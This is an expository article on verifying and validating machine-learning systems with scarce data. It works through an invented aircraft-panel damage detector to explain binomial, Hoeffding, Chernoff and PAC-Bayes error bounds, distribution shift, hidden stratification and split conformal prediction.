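# Verifying and validating machine-learning systems when data are scarce

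## Why scarce data make a learned system hard to check

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a system that tells damaged aircraft panels from sound ones, engineers collect photographs of both kinds, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters of a mathematical model until its answers agree with most of the labels. Any system that gets its behaviour wholly or partly this way is a learned system. Such systems are now used in cars, hospitals and maintenance hangars, where a wrong answer can injure someone, so their makers have to justify trust in them before use. They usually do this by testing the system on examples that were not used in training. Either set of examples can be too small, which may leave the makers with a system that learned too little, a test too weak to reveal it, or, often, both.

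### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what people need in its intended use. *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (Casadei, 2026) summarizes them with the usual questions, "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?"

For ordinary software, verification and validation draw on different evidence. For example, a program might have to sound a warning when an aircraft descends below a set height with its wheels up. To verify it, an engineer can trace that requirement to particular lines of code, analyse the code without running it, and test each branch. Sometimes a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, can prove whether the program meets the requirement. A program can pass verification and still sound needless warnings on normal approaches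 because the height in the requirement was badly chosen. Validation catches that mistake by testing the program with real pilots on real approaches.

Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for a dent, because nobody knows how to define a dent in terms of pixels. The specification of a learned component is instead its set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts it, and it is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. For inputs outside that set, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two known ones should get an answer between theirs. An engineer can still inspect the code and confirm that it multiplies matrices correctly, but this doesn't show whether the system can recognize a dent. No explicit requirement covers the learned parameters, and Casadei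 concludes that one can judge their correctness only statistically. Formal proofs exist for some narrow properties, for instance that changing the pixels by less than a stated amount will not change the answer. The National Academies found that these methods do not scale to large networks, so verification relies mostly on testing.

Aviation regulators have reached a similar conclusion. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole, but shifts the effort for learned parts towards the data and towards performance on inputs the developers have not seen. One awkward result is that verification and validation both depend on labelled data. Developers have to use such data to check whether the system reproduces its examples and, separately, whether those were the right examples.

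The word "validation" can also cause confusion. In machine learning, it usually means the repeated evaluation that developers do during training to tune the algorithm. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) contrasts this with validation in engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. From here on, "validation" has only the engineering sense.

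### A damage detector with 300 test photographs

In an invented example, a maintenance firm builds a detector that classifies a photograph of an aircraft panel as "damage" or "no damage". The firm splits its 2,400 labelled photographs into three sets. It uses 2,000 (the training set) to fit the detector's parameters, 100 (the calibration set) to choose the score above which the detector reports damage, and the remaining 300 (the test set) only to measure error. The test results look good, with 291 of the 300 photographs (97%) classified correctly.

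| Test photographs | Number | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged panels | 270 | 3 false alarms |
| Dents and cracks | 27 | 4 missed |
| Lightning-strike burns | 3 | 2 missed |
| All | 300 | 9 |

Twelve of the 300 photographs show wet panels, and two of the false alarms come from those twelve. None of the photographs shows a panel at night.

Real projects have had less data. Bouarfa, Doğru and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Automated Aircraft Maintenance Inspection*, built a dent detector from 55 photographs, some from the internet and some from their own hangar. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *J-DDL*, combined real and synthetic pictures to assemble 8,091 images covering 11 types of damage to fighter aircraft. Many inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so a missed defect can become a safety problem. EASA warns that inspectors may look less carefully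 at an image the machine has passed, even when a human signs off on the final decision.

The firm does not ultimately care about these 300 photographs. It cares about the true error rate, the share of mistakes the detector would make over the whole population of inputs it is meant for. If f is the detector, X a photograph drawn at random from that population and Y its correct label, the true error rate is

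R = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

The test gives an estimate of R, here 9/300 = 3%. This estimate can be trusted only if the test cases are drawn independently from the same population the system will meet in use. This assumption, called independent sampling, is easy to violate without noticing. For example, ten photographs of one dent from different angles are closer to one test case than to ten. Choosing cases deliberately also violates the assumption, and Ashmore and colleagues observe that a verification set may include cases picked to demonstrate something particular. Those cases are useful, but when they are mixed with the random ones, the overall percentage no longer estimates R.

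A difference between the population behind the data and the one met in use is called distribution shift. The detector need not change at all for its error rate to move. On the test set it misses 6 of 30 damaged panels (20%) and raises a false alarm on 3 of 270 sound ones (1.1%). With one panel in ten damaged, that makes

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1.1% = 3%.

After a hailstorm, half the panels might have dents. If both rates stay as they were, the error becomes

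0.50 × 20% + 0.50 × 1.1% ≈ 10.6%.

Shift also arises when a system trained on simulated pictures is used on real ones, or when it enters conditions that the training data barely covered.

Engineers write an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The detector's might cover painted metal panels, photographed from one to three metres away, dry or wet, by day or under floodlights at night. With the domain written down, engineers can see that the 97% does not cover all of it, because the firm has never tested the detector at night.

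"Coverage" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Data coverage is how much of the operational design domain the data contain examples of. Interval coverage applies to systems that answer with a range of values or a set of labels, such as "dent or scratch", and is how often that range or set contains the truth. A detector could reach 90% interval coverage on daytime photographs even if its data included no night photographs. EASA wants data sets to be complete, meaning that they sufficiently cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning that their make-up resembles what the system will meet in use. These requirements can conflict. If night work is 1% of the job, a representative set of 300 photographs has about three taken at night, too few to learn much about how the system performs then.

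More data would reduce some of the detector's uncertainty but not all of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. For example, the detector is unreliable on lightning burns partly because it trained on so few. Irreducible noise would remain however many photographs were added, at least with the same camera and the same labelling. A shallow dent and a reflection can look identical in a blurred picture, and people disagree about labels. Bouarfa and colleagues remark that one inspector may accept what another calls damage. In their own tests, the dents found and missed add up to 118 in one round and 123 in the next, even though the photographs were apparently the same.

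### Four kinds of scarcity

Data can be scarce in four ways: too few examples overall, too few of one class, too few from one operating condition, or failures too rare to appear in any test. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which kind of shortage is present.

A shortage of examples makes every measurement unsteady. Bouarfa and colleagues had 55 photographs. They trained a dent detector on nine tenths of them and tested it on the remaining five or six, repeating this ten times so that each photograph was used for testing once. Recall, the share of real dents that the detector found, ranged from 14% to 68% across the ten rounds. In the lowest round, the detector found one dent out of seven. After further training, it found four out of six in the same round, or 67%. That jump is weak evidence of improvement because it rests on so few dents. The rise in average recall over all ten rounds,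 from 46% to 57%, is better evidence.

A large data set can still hold very few examples of one class. Most inspected metal is sound, and some kinds of damage are rarer than others. *Classification of Damages on Aircraft Inspection Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a study of drone inspection after lightning strikes, which used limited and imbalanced data and aimed to miss as few of the small burns as possible. The invented firm has three burns in its test set, and its detector missed two of them. If one photograph had been different, the miss rate for burns could have been 33% or 100% instead of 67%. Adding a thousand pictures of intact panels would not make that estimate more precise.

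A shortage of data from one operating condition is harder to spot, because labels usually record what is in the picture and seldom how it was taken. The detector that Bouarfa and colleagues built reported some raindrops and rivets as dents. A firm that took photographs only in a dry hangar would never discover the errors with raindrops, however many photographs it took, because it would need photographs taken in the rain.

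Some failures are too rare to appear in any test set of practical size. Suppose a combination of glare, wet paint and a hairline crack makes the detector fail every time, and occurs in one photograph in 10,000. If the firm tests the detector on 300 independently drawn photographs, the chance that none of them includes this combination is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. Gaulin's *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards* quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates near one in a billion. Taken at face value, these error rates differ by a factor of thirty million or more, but the comparison is loose because accuracy is measured per input and aviation failures are usually counted per flight hour.

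### Four questions, and what an average can answer

Someone who has to decide whether to put the detector to work needs answers to four questions:

1. How large could the true error rate be, given the few tests there are?
2. Are the training data enough, or would more of them make the system better?
3. Which conditions in the operational design domain do the data leave out?
4. When a new photograph arrives, is it one that the data support?

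An error bound gives an upper limit on the true error rate, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A bound of 100% for a classifier is correct but useless because it rules out no error rate, and the literature calls it vacuous. A new photograph may also be an unfamiliar input, one unlike anything in the training data, which most papers call "out-of-distribution". A system that recognises such an input can abstain, which means it declines to answer and hands the case to a person or a fallback.

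A good average accuracy resolves only part of the question of size and none of the other questions. The 97% is an estimate from one draw of 300 photographs, and another draw would have given a different figure. It also weights all mistakes equally, though some are much more serious than others. A detector that labelled every photograph "no damage" would score 90% on the same test. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which the agency commissioned from outside contractors, includes a case on aircraft damage inspection with a target of 95% accuracy. The report lists as open issues what that figure means and how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

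A high average can hide serious failures. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a medical-imaging model that was right 89% of the time on men with a high body-mass index but caught only about 10% of the positive cases among them. Its accuracy was high because few of these men had the condition, so a model that nearly always answered "no" was usually right. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the established term for this, hidden stratification, which means strong overall performance alongside consistent failure on an important subset.

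The obvious remedy is to report error separately for each subgroup, but every split leaves fewer examples in each part. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of breakdown, calls for a separate confidence interval for each subgroup and notes that anyone who examines many subgroups is likely to find some differences that are due to chance. This approach also requires knowing which subgroups to examine. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial flaws to real data and treated only one as known. Splitting the results by the known flaw missed the much larger performance gaps caused by the other. The maintenance firm would have the same problem if its detector failed on one brand of paint and nobody had recorded which brand was used.

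Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Mathematical proofs can give error bounds that hold whenever their assumptions do, and can show that some guarantees are impossible. Controlled experiments can show how close a method comes to a known answer. In these experiments, researchers often simulate scarcity by holding back most of a large data set. Records of systems in operation can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Certification trials, which take a real or realistic system through the approval steps, can show which arguments a regulator is willing to accept.

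## Mathematical proof: bounding average error from a small sample

The maintenance firm's detector got nine of its 300 test photographs wrong, but its true error rate R could be higher than 3%. Probability theory limits how much higher, and the limit does not depend on how the detector works or how many parameters it has. The limit is valid only if the firm finished the detector before looking at the test photographs and the assumption of independent sampling holds.

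### The exact bound from a test set

Under these conditions each test is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R. The number of wrong answers in n tests then follows the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is p, the probability of k wrong answers or fewer is

F(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the n tests go wrong. F shrinks as p grows, because a worse detector is less likely to make so few mistakes.

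The firm next chooses δ, the risk it will accept of announcing a false bound. A δ of 5% gives 95% confidence. It then rejects every error rate p at which a result this good would have had a probability below δ. The largest rate that survives is the error bound:

U(k) = the largest p for which F(k, n, p) ≥ δ.

For nine errors in 300 tests, U is 5.2%. A detector with a true error rate of 5.2% would have a 5% chance of making nine or fewer errors.

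To prove that the bound has 95% confidence, suppose the true error rate is R. The bound is false only if the firm has rejected R, and the firm rejects R only after seeing a count k so low that F(k, n, R) is below δ. Call the highest such count c. The chance of seeing c errors or fewer is F(c, n, R), which is below δ by the definition of c. The procedure therefore produces a false bound less than 5% of the time, whatever the value of R. The 95% describes the procedure over all the test sets the firm might have drawn, not the probability that this detector's error rate is below 5.2%.

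Clopper and Pearson published this construction in 1934, and machine-learning researchers know it as the binomial tail bound, in the form John Langford gave it in 2005. Software often reports the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses half of δ for a lower limit, so its upper limit is slightly higher. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) points out that no bound on the error rate of a binomial variable can be tighter, because this one computes the exact worst case.

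The firm can apply the same formula to any part of its test set. The detector missed six of 30 damaged panels, so the bound on its miss rate for damaged panels is 35.7%. It missed two of three lightning burns, so the bound for those is 98.3%, which is almost useless.

### A perfect score

When the detector makes no mistakes at all, only the first term of the sum remains, and the firm keeps every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ δ. The bound becomes

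U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Thirty tests without an error give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. A detector with that error rate still has a 5% chance of getting all 30 photographs right. With 300 error-free tests, the bound falls to 0.99%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule also implies that showing an error rate is below p takes about 3/p error-free tests. For a rate of one in a billion, that is about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one test per second. Each error increases the number of tests needed. To show an error rate below 5%, the firm needs 59 tests if the system makes no errors, 93 if it makes one and 124 if it makes two.

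### Simpler formulas and what they cost

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, because it needs no table or computer. If r is the observed error rate, then with confidence 1 − δ

R ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's bound also works for graded scores between 0 and 1, where the binomial formula does not apply. Its weakness is that it adds the same margin for every r, even though counts of rare events vary much less than counts of common ones.

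The Chernoff bound does better. It measures the gap between the observed rate q and a candidate rate p by

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they separate. The bound is the largest p for which kl(r, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. For a perfect score, kl(0, p) is simply −ln(1 − p), and the Chernoff bound coincides with the exact one.

| Errors in tests | Observed rate | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
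|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30 | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 14.9% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 7.1% |
| 9 in 300 | 3% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.1% |

All the bounds in the table hold with 95% confidence. The choice of formula matters when tests are expensive, because showing that the error rate is at most 1% takes 299 error-free tests with the exact bound and 14,979 with Hoeffding's. A firm with a few hundred labelled photographs has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a plain count of errors. Simulations comparing interval methods confirm that even the exact bound tends to be higher than 95% confidence requires.

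### Splitting the tests by condition

A bound on the average error can hide poor performance in one condition, just as the average itself can. If night photographs made up 0.9% of the work, the detector could fail on every one of them without exceeding an overall bound of 0.99%. The firm may therefore want a separate bound for each condition.

Suppose the firm runs 300 tests, 30 in each of ten conditions, and finds no errors. The bound for each condition is 9.5%, about ten times the overall bound. Each of these bounds also has a 5% risk of being false, and with ten separate samples the chance that at least one is false can reach 40%. If the firm wants 95% confidence that all ten hold together, the standard remedy is to divide the 5% risk equally, giving each condition a δ of 0.5%. The bound for each then rises to 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or 16.2%. Lowering every bound to 1% with the same joint confidence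 would take 528 error-free tests per condition, or 5,280 in all, compared with 299 for a single overall bound of 1%.

The firm can avoid the higher figure by committing in advance to make a claim only if all 300 tests succeed. If they do, it can state a bound of 9.5% for all ten conditions at once, because any condition with a higher error rate would pass its own 30 tests less than one time in twenty. If even one test fails, the firm can't state a bound for any condition. The method that gives 16.2% lets the firm report a bound for every condition however the tests turn out.

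### Reused test sets and repeated questions

The proof assumed that the firm finished the detector before seeing the test results. Suppose instead that it trains 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 10%, tests them all on the same 30 photographs and keeps one that makes no mistakes. Any one version passes all 30 tests with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes would be 58%. The firm would then announce a bound of 9.5% for a detector whose error rate is 10%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the 58% by an amount nobody knows in advance.

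The firm can again correct for this by dividing δ, this time among the 20 versions, which raises the bound to 18.1%. This works only if the firm counts every version it tried, including those it adjusted after looking at the test results. When engineers keep adjusting a detector until it passes, it is hard to say how many versions they might have tried, so the usual solution is a fresh test set.

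Extending a test after a bad result is a milder form of the same problem. A firm that plans 59 tests, sees one error and then runs 34 more tests to reach the 93 that allow one error gets two chances to pass. A detector with an error rate of exactly 5% would pass this procedure 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The other condition, independent sampling, fails when several tests share a cause of error. If 300 photographs show only 30 panels, ten pictures of each, and the detector gets either all ten pictures of a panel right or all ten wrong, the firm has in effect run 30 tests. A perfect score then supports a bound of 9.5% rather than 0.99%. A detector that fails on 5% of panels would have a 21% chance of passing, compared with about two in ten million if all 300 tests were independent.

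Benchmarks that ask several questions about each image raise the same difficulty. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for speeding up AI systems that answer questions about pictures. A small model answers, zooms in on part of the picture and answers again. If the two answers agree and the model is at least 98% confident in both, the method accepts the answer (a "certified exit"). Ding and Zhang tested the method on 10,791 questions and report that all 681 certified exits were correct, but that these came from only 182 images.

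If the 681 answers were independent tests, the zero-error rule would give a bound of 0.44%. But questions about the same image share its blur, lighting and clutter, so it is safer to treat each image as one test. With 182 error-free images, the bound is 1.6%, nearly four times as high. This bound applies to the share of such images on which at least one accepted answer would be wrong, rather than the error rate per answer. Both bounds hold only if the benchmark images resemble a random draw from the images the system will be used on.

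### Bounds that use the training data

The firm cannot train on the photographs in its test set, which matters most when it has only a few dozen. Using the training error as evidence instead would avoid this problem, but that error is likely to be too low because the algorithm picked this detector for doing well on the training examples. The same bias arises when the firm picks the best of 20 versions, but training chooses among far more candidates.

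Dividing δ still works in principle. Before seeing any data, the firm assigns each candidate detector h a share P(h) of the risk, with all the shares adding up to 1. With confidence 1 − δ, the bounds for all candidates then hold at once, including the bound for whichever one training selects. Theorists call the result an Occam bound. For a candidate with no errors on N training examples it is

R(h) ≤ 1 − (P(h) × δ)^(1/N).

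Equal shares amount to counting parameters and give useless bounds. A small neural network with one million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With the firm's 2,000 training photographs and no training errors, the bound differs from 100% only after more than 4,800 decimal places. To get the bound below 50%, the firm would need about 32 million photographs with no training errors, roughly one for each bit.

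In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tried to bound the error of large language models using the number of internal features a model activates, on the order of 10,000, instead of its billions of parameters. Their bound still needs about 50,000 evaluation samples before it beats a random guess. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the finished model would be tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation of why such models work on new text.

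The PAC-Bayes bound improves on equal shares in two ways. It lets the firm favour some candidates in advance, and it spreads the final choice over a group of similar candidates instead of a single one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) In its most common form it states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

The terms mean the following:

- P, the prior, is a probability distribution over candidate detectors that the firm fixes before seeing the data.
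- Q, the posterior, is the distribution that training produces. For each new photograph, the system draws one detector at random from Q and uses its answer.
- r(Q) is the average training error of detectors drawn from Q, and R(Q) is their average true error rate.
- N is the number of training examples.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It measures how far training moved away from the prior. If training settles on a single detector to which the prior gave a weight of 13.5%, the divergence is 2.
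- kl is the same measure of the gap between two error rates as in the Chernoff bound.

For any one detector h, the quantity exp(N × kl(r(h), R(h))) has an average of at most 2√N over all the training sets the firm might draw. This bound still holds after averaging over the prior P, because the firm fixed P before seeing the data. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with confidence 1 − δ, the average under P is at most 2√N/δ for the training set in hand. A standard inequality then bounds the average of N × kl(r(h), R(h)) under Q by KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of that average under P. Because kl is convex, the kl between the average error rates under Q is no larger than the average kl. The probabilistic step involves only P, so the result holds for every Q at once, even one that the algorithm chose to make the bound as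 small as possible.

With 30 training examples, no training errors, a divergence of 2 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is (2 + 5.39)/30 = 0.246, so the bound is 1 − e^(−0.246), or 21.8%. The firm could instead train on 15 examples and test on the other 15. If the detector passes all 15 tests, the exact binomial bound is 18.1%, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound. If it makes one mistake, the binomial bound rises to 27.9%, and training on half the data makes a mistake more likely.

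### How tight a bound from 30 examples can be

In the example just given, the term ln(2√N) contributes more to the bound than the divergence does. Without that term, the bound would be 15.3%, well below the 18.1% from holding out half the data. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a better choice of formula could remove this kind of looseness.

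They started from a general theorem that covers many PAC-Bayes bounds. It allows any convex function in place of kl as the measure of the gap between training error and true error, and each function gives a different bound. One family, due to Olivier Catoni, has a free parameter β:

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/N)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

This formula avoids the awkward term, but the firm has to choose β before seeing the data. A large β helps only if there are very few training errors. With β = 5, the bound in the example above is 15.4%. If the training error had been 10%, the same β would have given 49%, compared with 42% from the standard formula.

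Foong and colleagues proved that for any fixed data set, no convex function gives a tighter bound than the best member of Catoni's family. That best bound equals the standard formula with ln(2√N) removed. Because β must be chosen before seeing the data, this does not show that the shortened formula is itself a valid bound. But when the data are drawn at random and the convex function is fixed in advance, the bound cannot be lower on average than the shortened formula. If a practitioner's bound is already close to the shortened formula, a different convex function would not help much.

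If training leaves the prior unchanged, the divergence is zero and the shortened formula becomes the Chernoff bound for a test set, which is looser than the exact binomial bound whenever there are any errors. Because of the floor, no choice of convex function can make the general theorem match the exact bound, even in this simplest case.

Foong and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with an experiment designed to show every bound at its best. Each task was to separate two classes of points on a line, given 30 or 60 labelled examples. They generated the tasks from random curves and kept only those with roughly balanced classes, so that always guessing the more common class would be wrong about half the time. They used 80,000 practice tasks to tune a separate learning algorithm for each type of bound, along with the prior and, where the bound allowed it, the convex function.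 They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence. For each task they also drew 300 extra points to estimate the true error rate.

The experiments varied how much of the data went into a first stage. For test-set bounds, this stage was training, and the rest of the data was held out. For PAC-Bayes, it was choosing a prior, after which the posterior could still learn from all the points. The standard kl formula gave the loosest bounds. Catoni's family and a convex function learned from the practice tasks gave almost equal bounds, both very close to the floor. When 40% of the data was used to choose the prior, these two gave slightly tighter bounds than any Chernoff test-set bound.

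The exact binomial bound was still tighter than all the others. It was tightest with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, which for 30 points means 12 and 18. But the classifier trained on those 12 points had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier trained on all 30. A firm that must prove an error rate to a regulator would therefore hold data back, while one that mainly wants few mistakes would train on everything. Testing first and then retraining on all the data does not give both the tighter bound and the lower error rate, because the test did not cover the retrained classifier.

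The experiment favoured PAC-Bayes by giving it 80,000 similar tasks to tune on, which real projects do not have. The simple test-set bound's better performance is therefore more convincing. However, the tasks had a single input dimension and the priors were all Gaussian, so the size of the gap may differ for photographs.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced bounds below 100% in settings where earlier ones were vacuous, although few of the data sets are small. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, come closest to real scarcity. They left an existing language model unchanged and searched for the wording of an instruction, or prompt, that makes it classify online comments as hate speech or not, using at most 160 labelled examples per prompt. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, so short and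 natural prompts add little to the bound. Earlier bounds of this type were vacuous below about 1,000 examples.

The choice of prior made a large difference. Telling the language model beforehand that the text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech led the search to "Is this hate speech?", with a 90%-confidence bound of 46.8%. Without that hint, the best bound was 88.2%. For a yes-or-no task, 46.8% is barely better than a coin toss, although the prompt's measured test error was only 11.2%. If someone had written that prompt before seeing the examples, its 21 errors in 160 would have given an exact binomial bound of about 17%. The bound is about 30 percentage points higher because it has to account for the search.

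Bazinet and colleagues instead bound the error of a complicated model through a simpler surrogate that already has a good bound. The complicated model can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so the method suits a firm with few labels but many unlabelled photographs.

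The maintenance firm could use this to replace its tested detector, whose bound is 5.2%. If a new detector disagrees with the old one on 20 of 2,000 unlabelled photographs, the binomial bound on disagreement is 1.45%. The new detector's error rate is then at most 6.6%, with 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold. The firm could use the same method to bound the error of a retrained version of a tested detector. In experiments by Bazinet and colleagues, at 99% confidence, the tightest results came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, so the best guarantee still depended on a test-set bound. Older bounds based on the size of a network's weights exceeded 100 million per cent on the same digit-recognition task.

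A prior chosen without data usually lies far from any good network, which makes the divergence large and the bound vacuous. In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) learn the prior from the training data itself, without holding any data out. Their algorithm adds noise to limit how much any one example can influence the result, and they add a penalty for the information that still leaks through. This gave error bounds below 100% for networks with up to 13 million parameters. They warn that such bounds are conservative and should not guide practitioners.

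| Work | Task | Data | Error bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Hate speech, two classes | 160 comments | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Handwritten digits, ten classes | 60,000 images | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Small colour pictures, ten classes | 50,000 images | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| Lampert and colleagues | Handwritten digits, ten classes | 60,000 images | 23.3% | 14.4% (in training) |
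| Lampert and colleagues | Small colour pictures, ten classes | 50,000 images | 71.6% | 53.4% (in training) |

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use formal verification to bound how much a model's loss could change if someone replaced one or more of its training examples. During training, their software computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached with such replacements. If no replacement can change the loss much, the model cannot have depended heavily on particular examples, and its performance on new data should be close to its performance in training. They tested the method on synthetic training sets of 10 to 10,000 points, image classifiers and the final layer of language-model classifiers. The resulting generalization bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier provable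 bounds of the same type, but they loosened as networks got deeper.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's main result bounds the gap between training and true error, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. They also bound the gap for a single detector, which is what someone deciding whether to use that detector needs, but they describe this bound as considerably looser. Certification projects have also tried statistical bounds on aviation models. For a finished detector and a few hundred labelled photographs, none of this recent work improves on the exact binomial bound.

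### Other populations and single photographs

All these bounds apply only to the population that supplied the data. When the hailstorm changed the mix of panels, the detector's error rate rose to 10.6%. The 5.2% bound would then be false, even though the firm calculated it correctly. Foong and colleagues caution that assuming independent sampling is probably unrealistic in fields such as health care, where people most want guarantees.

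The firm can protect itself against a change in the mix of cases if it bounds each class separately. The miss rate is at most 35.7%, and the false-alarm rate, from three errors in 270, is at most 2.8%. If half the panels are damaged, the overall error rate is at most

0.50 × 35.7% + 0.50 × 2.8% ≈ 19.3%,

with 90% confidence. This still assumes that dents and sound panels look as they did before. If the firm starts working at night, both rates can change, and the daytime tests put no limit on either.

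These bounds also do not apply to an individual photograph. A detector with an error rate below 1% might make its mistakes at random, or it might always fail on a particular brand of paint. The certificate would be the same in both cases, so an inspector looking at a panel with that paint could not use it to tell which kind of detector they had.

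## Mathematical proof: prediction sets and abstention with few calibration examples

The detector would be more useful to an inspector if it could indicate uncertainty about a photograph, either by giving more than one label or by abstaining. The firm can use its 100 calibration photographs to set the level of uncertainty at which it does so. Both approaches have proven guarantees, but those guarantees are weaker when the calibration set is small.

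### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answers into prediction sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits input x. For the detector, this could be one minus the probability it assigns to y.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples with its correct label, and sort the scores.
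3. Choose α, the share of misses to allow, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 100 photographs and α = 10%, k is 91. If the 91st smallest score is 0.7, the detector outputs every label to which it gives a probability of at least 30%. When it gives "no damage" a probability of 80%, it outputs only that label, but at 60% it outputs both labels. The method also works for models that predict numbers. If a model estimates the length of a crack and the score is the size of its error, the output is the estimate plus or minus q.

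Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the guarantee "almost obvious", and the proof is short. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent sampling from one population ensures this. The score of the new input with its true label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The prediction set omits the true label only if that rank is above k, so

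P(the set contains the true label) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Tied scores can only raise this probability. The proof holds for any model and any score, but a poor score makes the prediction sets large, as Boman (2026) notes in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*.

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the set has to include every possible label. To avoid this, the firm needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples, which is 9 for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

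### How far one calibration set can miss the target

The probability in the proof is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. The firm has only one, and the intervals built from it could have coverage above or below 90%.

Let Q be the score that a fraction c of the population falls below. Interval coverage is less than c exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores are below Q. The number of such scores follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of low interval coverage is a binomial tail. If the scores have no ties, interval coverage itself follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1). For a 90% target this gives:

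| Calibration examples | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of interval coverage | Chance that it is below 80% | Level it exceeds with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 points | 13.4% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 19th | 6.3 points | 6.9% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 0.2% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | below 0.1% | 88.4% |

The last column is the binomial bound in another form. With 20 calibration examples, one score lies above the threshold, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate after one error in 20 tests is 21.6%. Vovk pointed out this similarity to test-set bounds.

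The firm should therefore expect its coverage to be a few points off target with only 100 photographs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 46% of predictors calibrated on 100 examples have interval coverage below 90%, and around 10% have coverage below 86%. Checking the predictor on fresh photographs adds noise. Even if its true coverage were exactly 90%, the coverage measured on 30 of them would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

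### A guarantee for the predictor in hand

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing a minimum interval coverage and a confidence level, then using the Beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that meets both. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a firm with 100 calibration examples would use the 96th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 91st.

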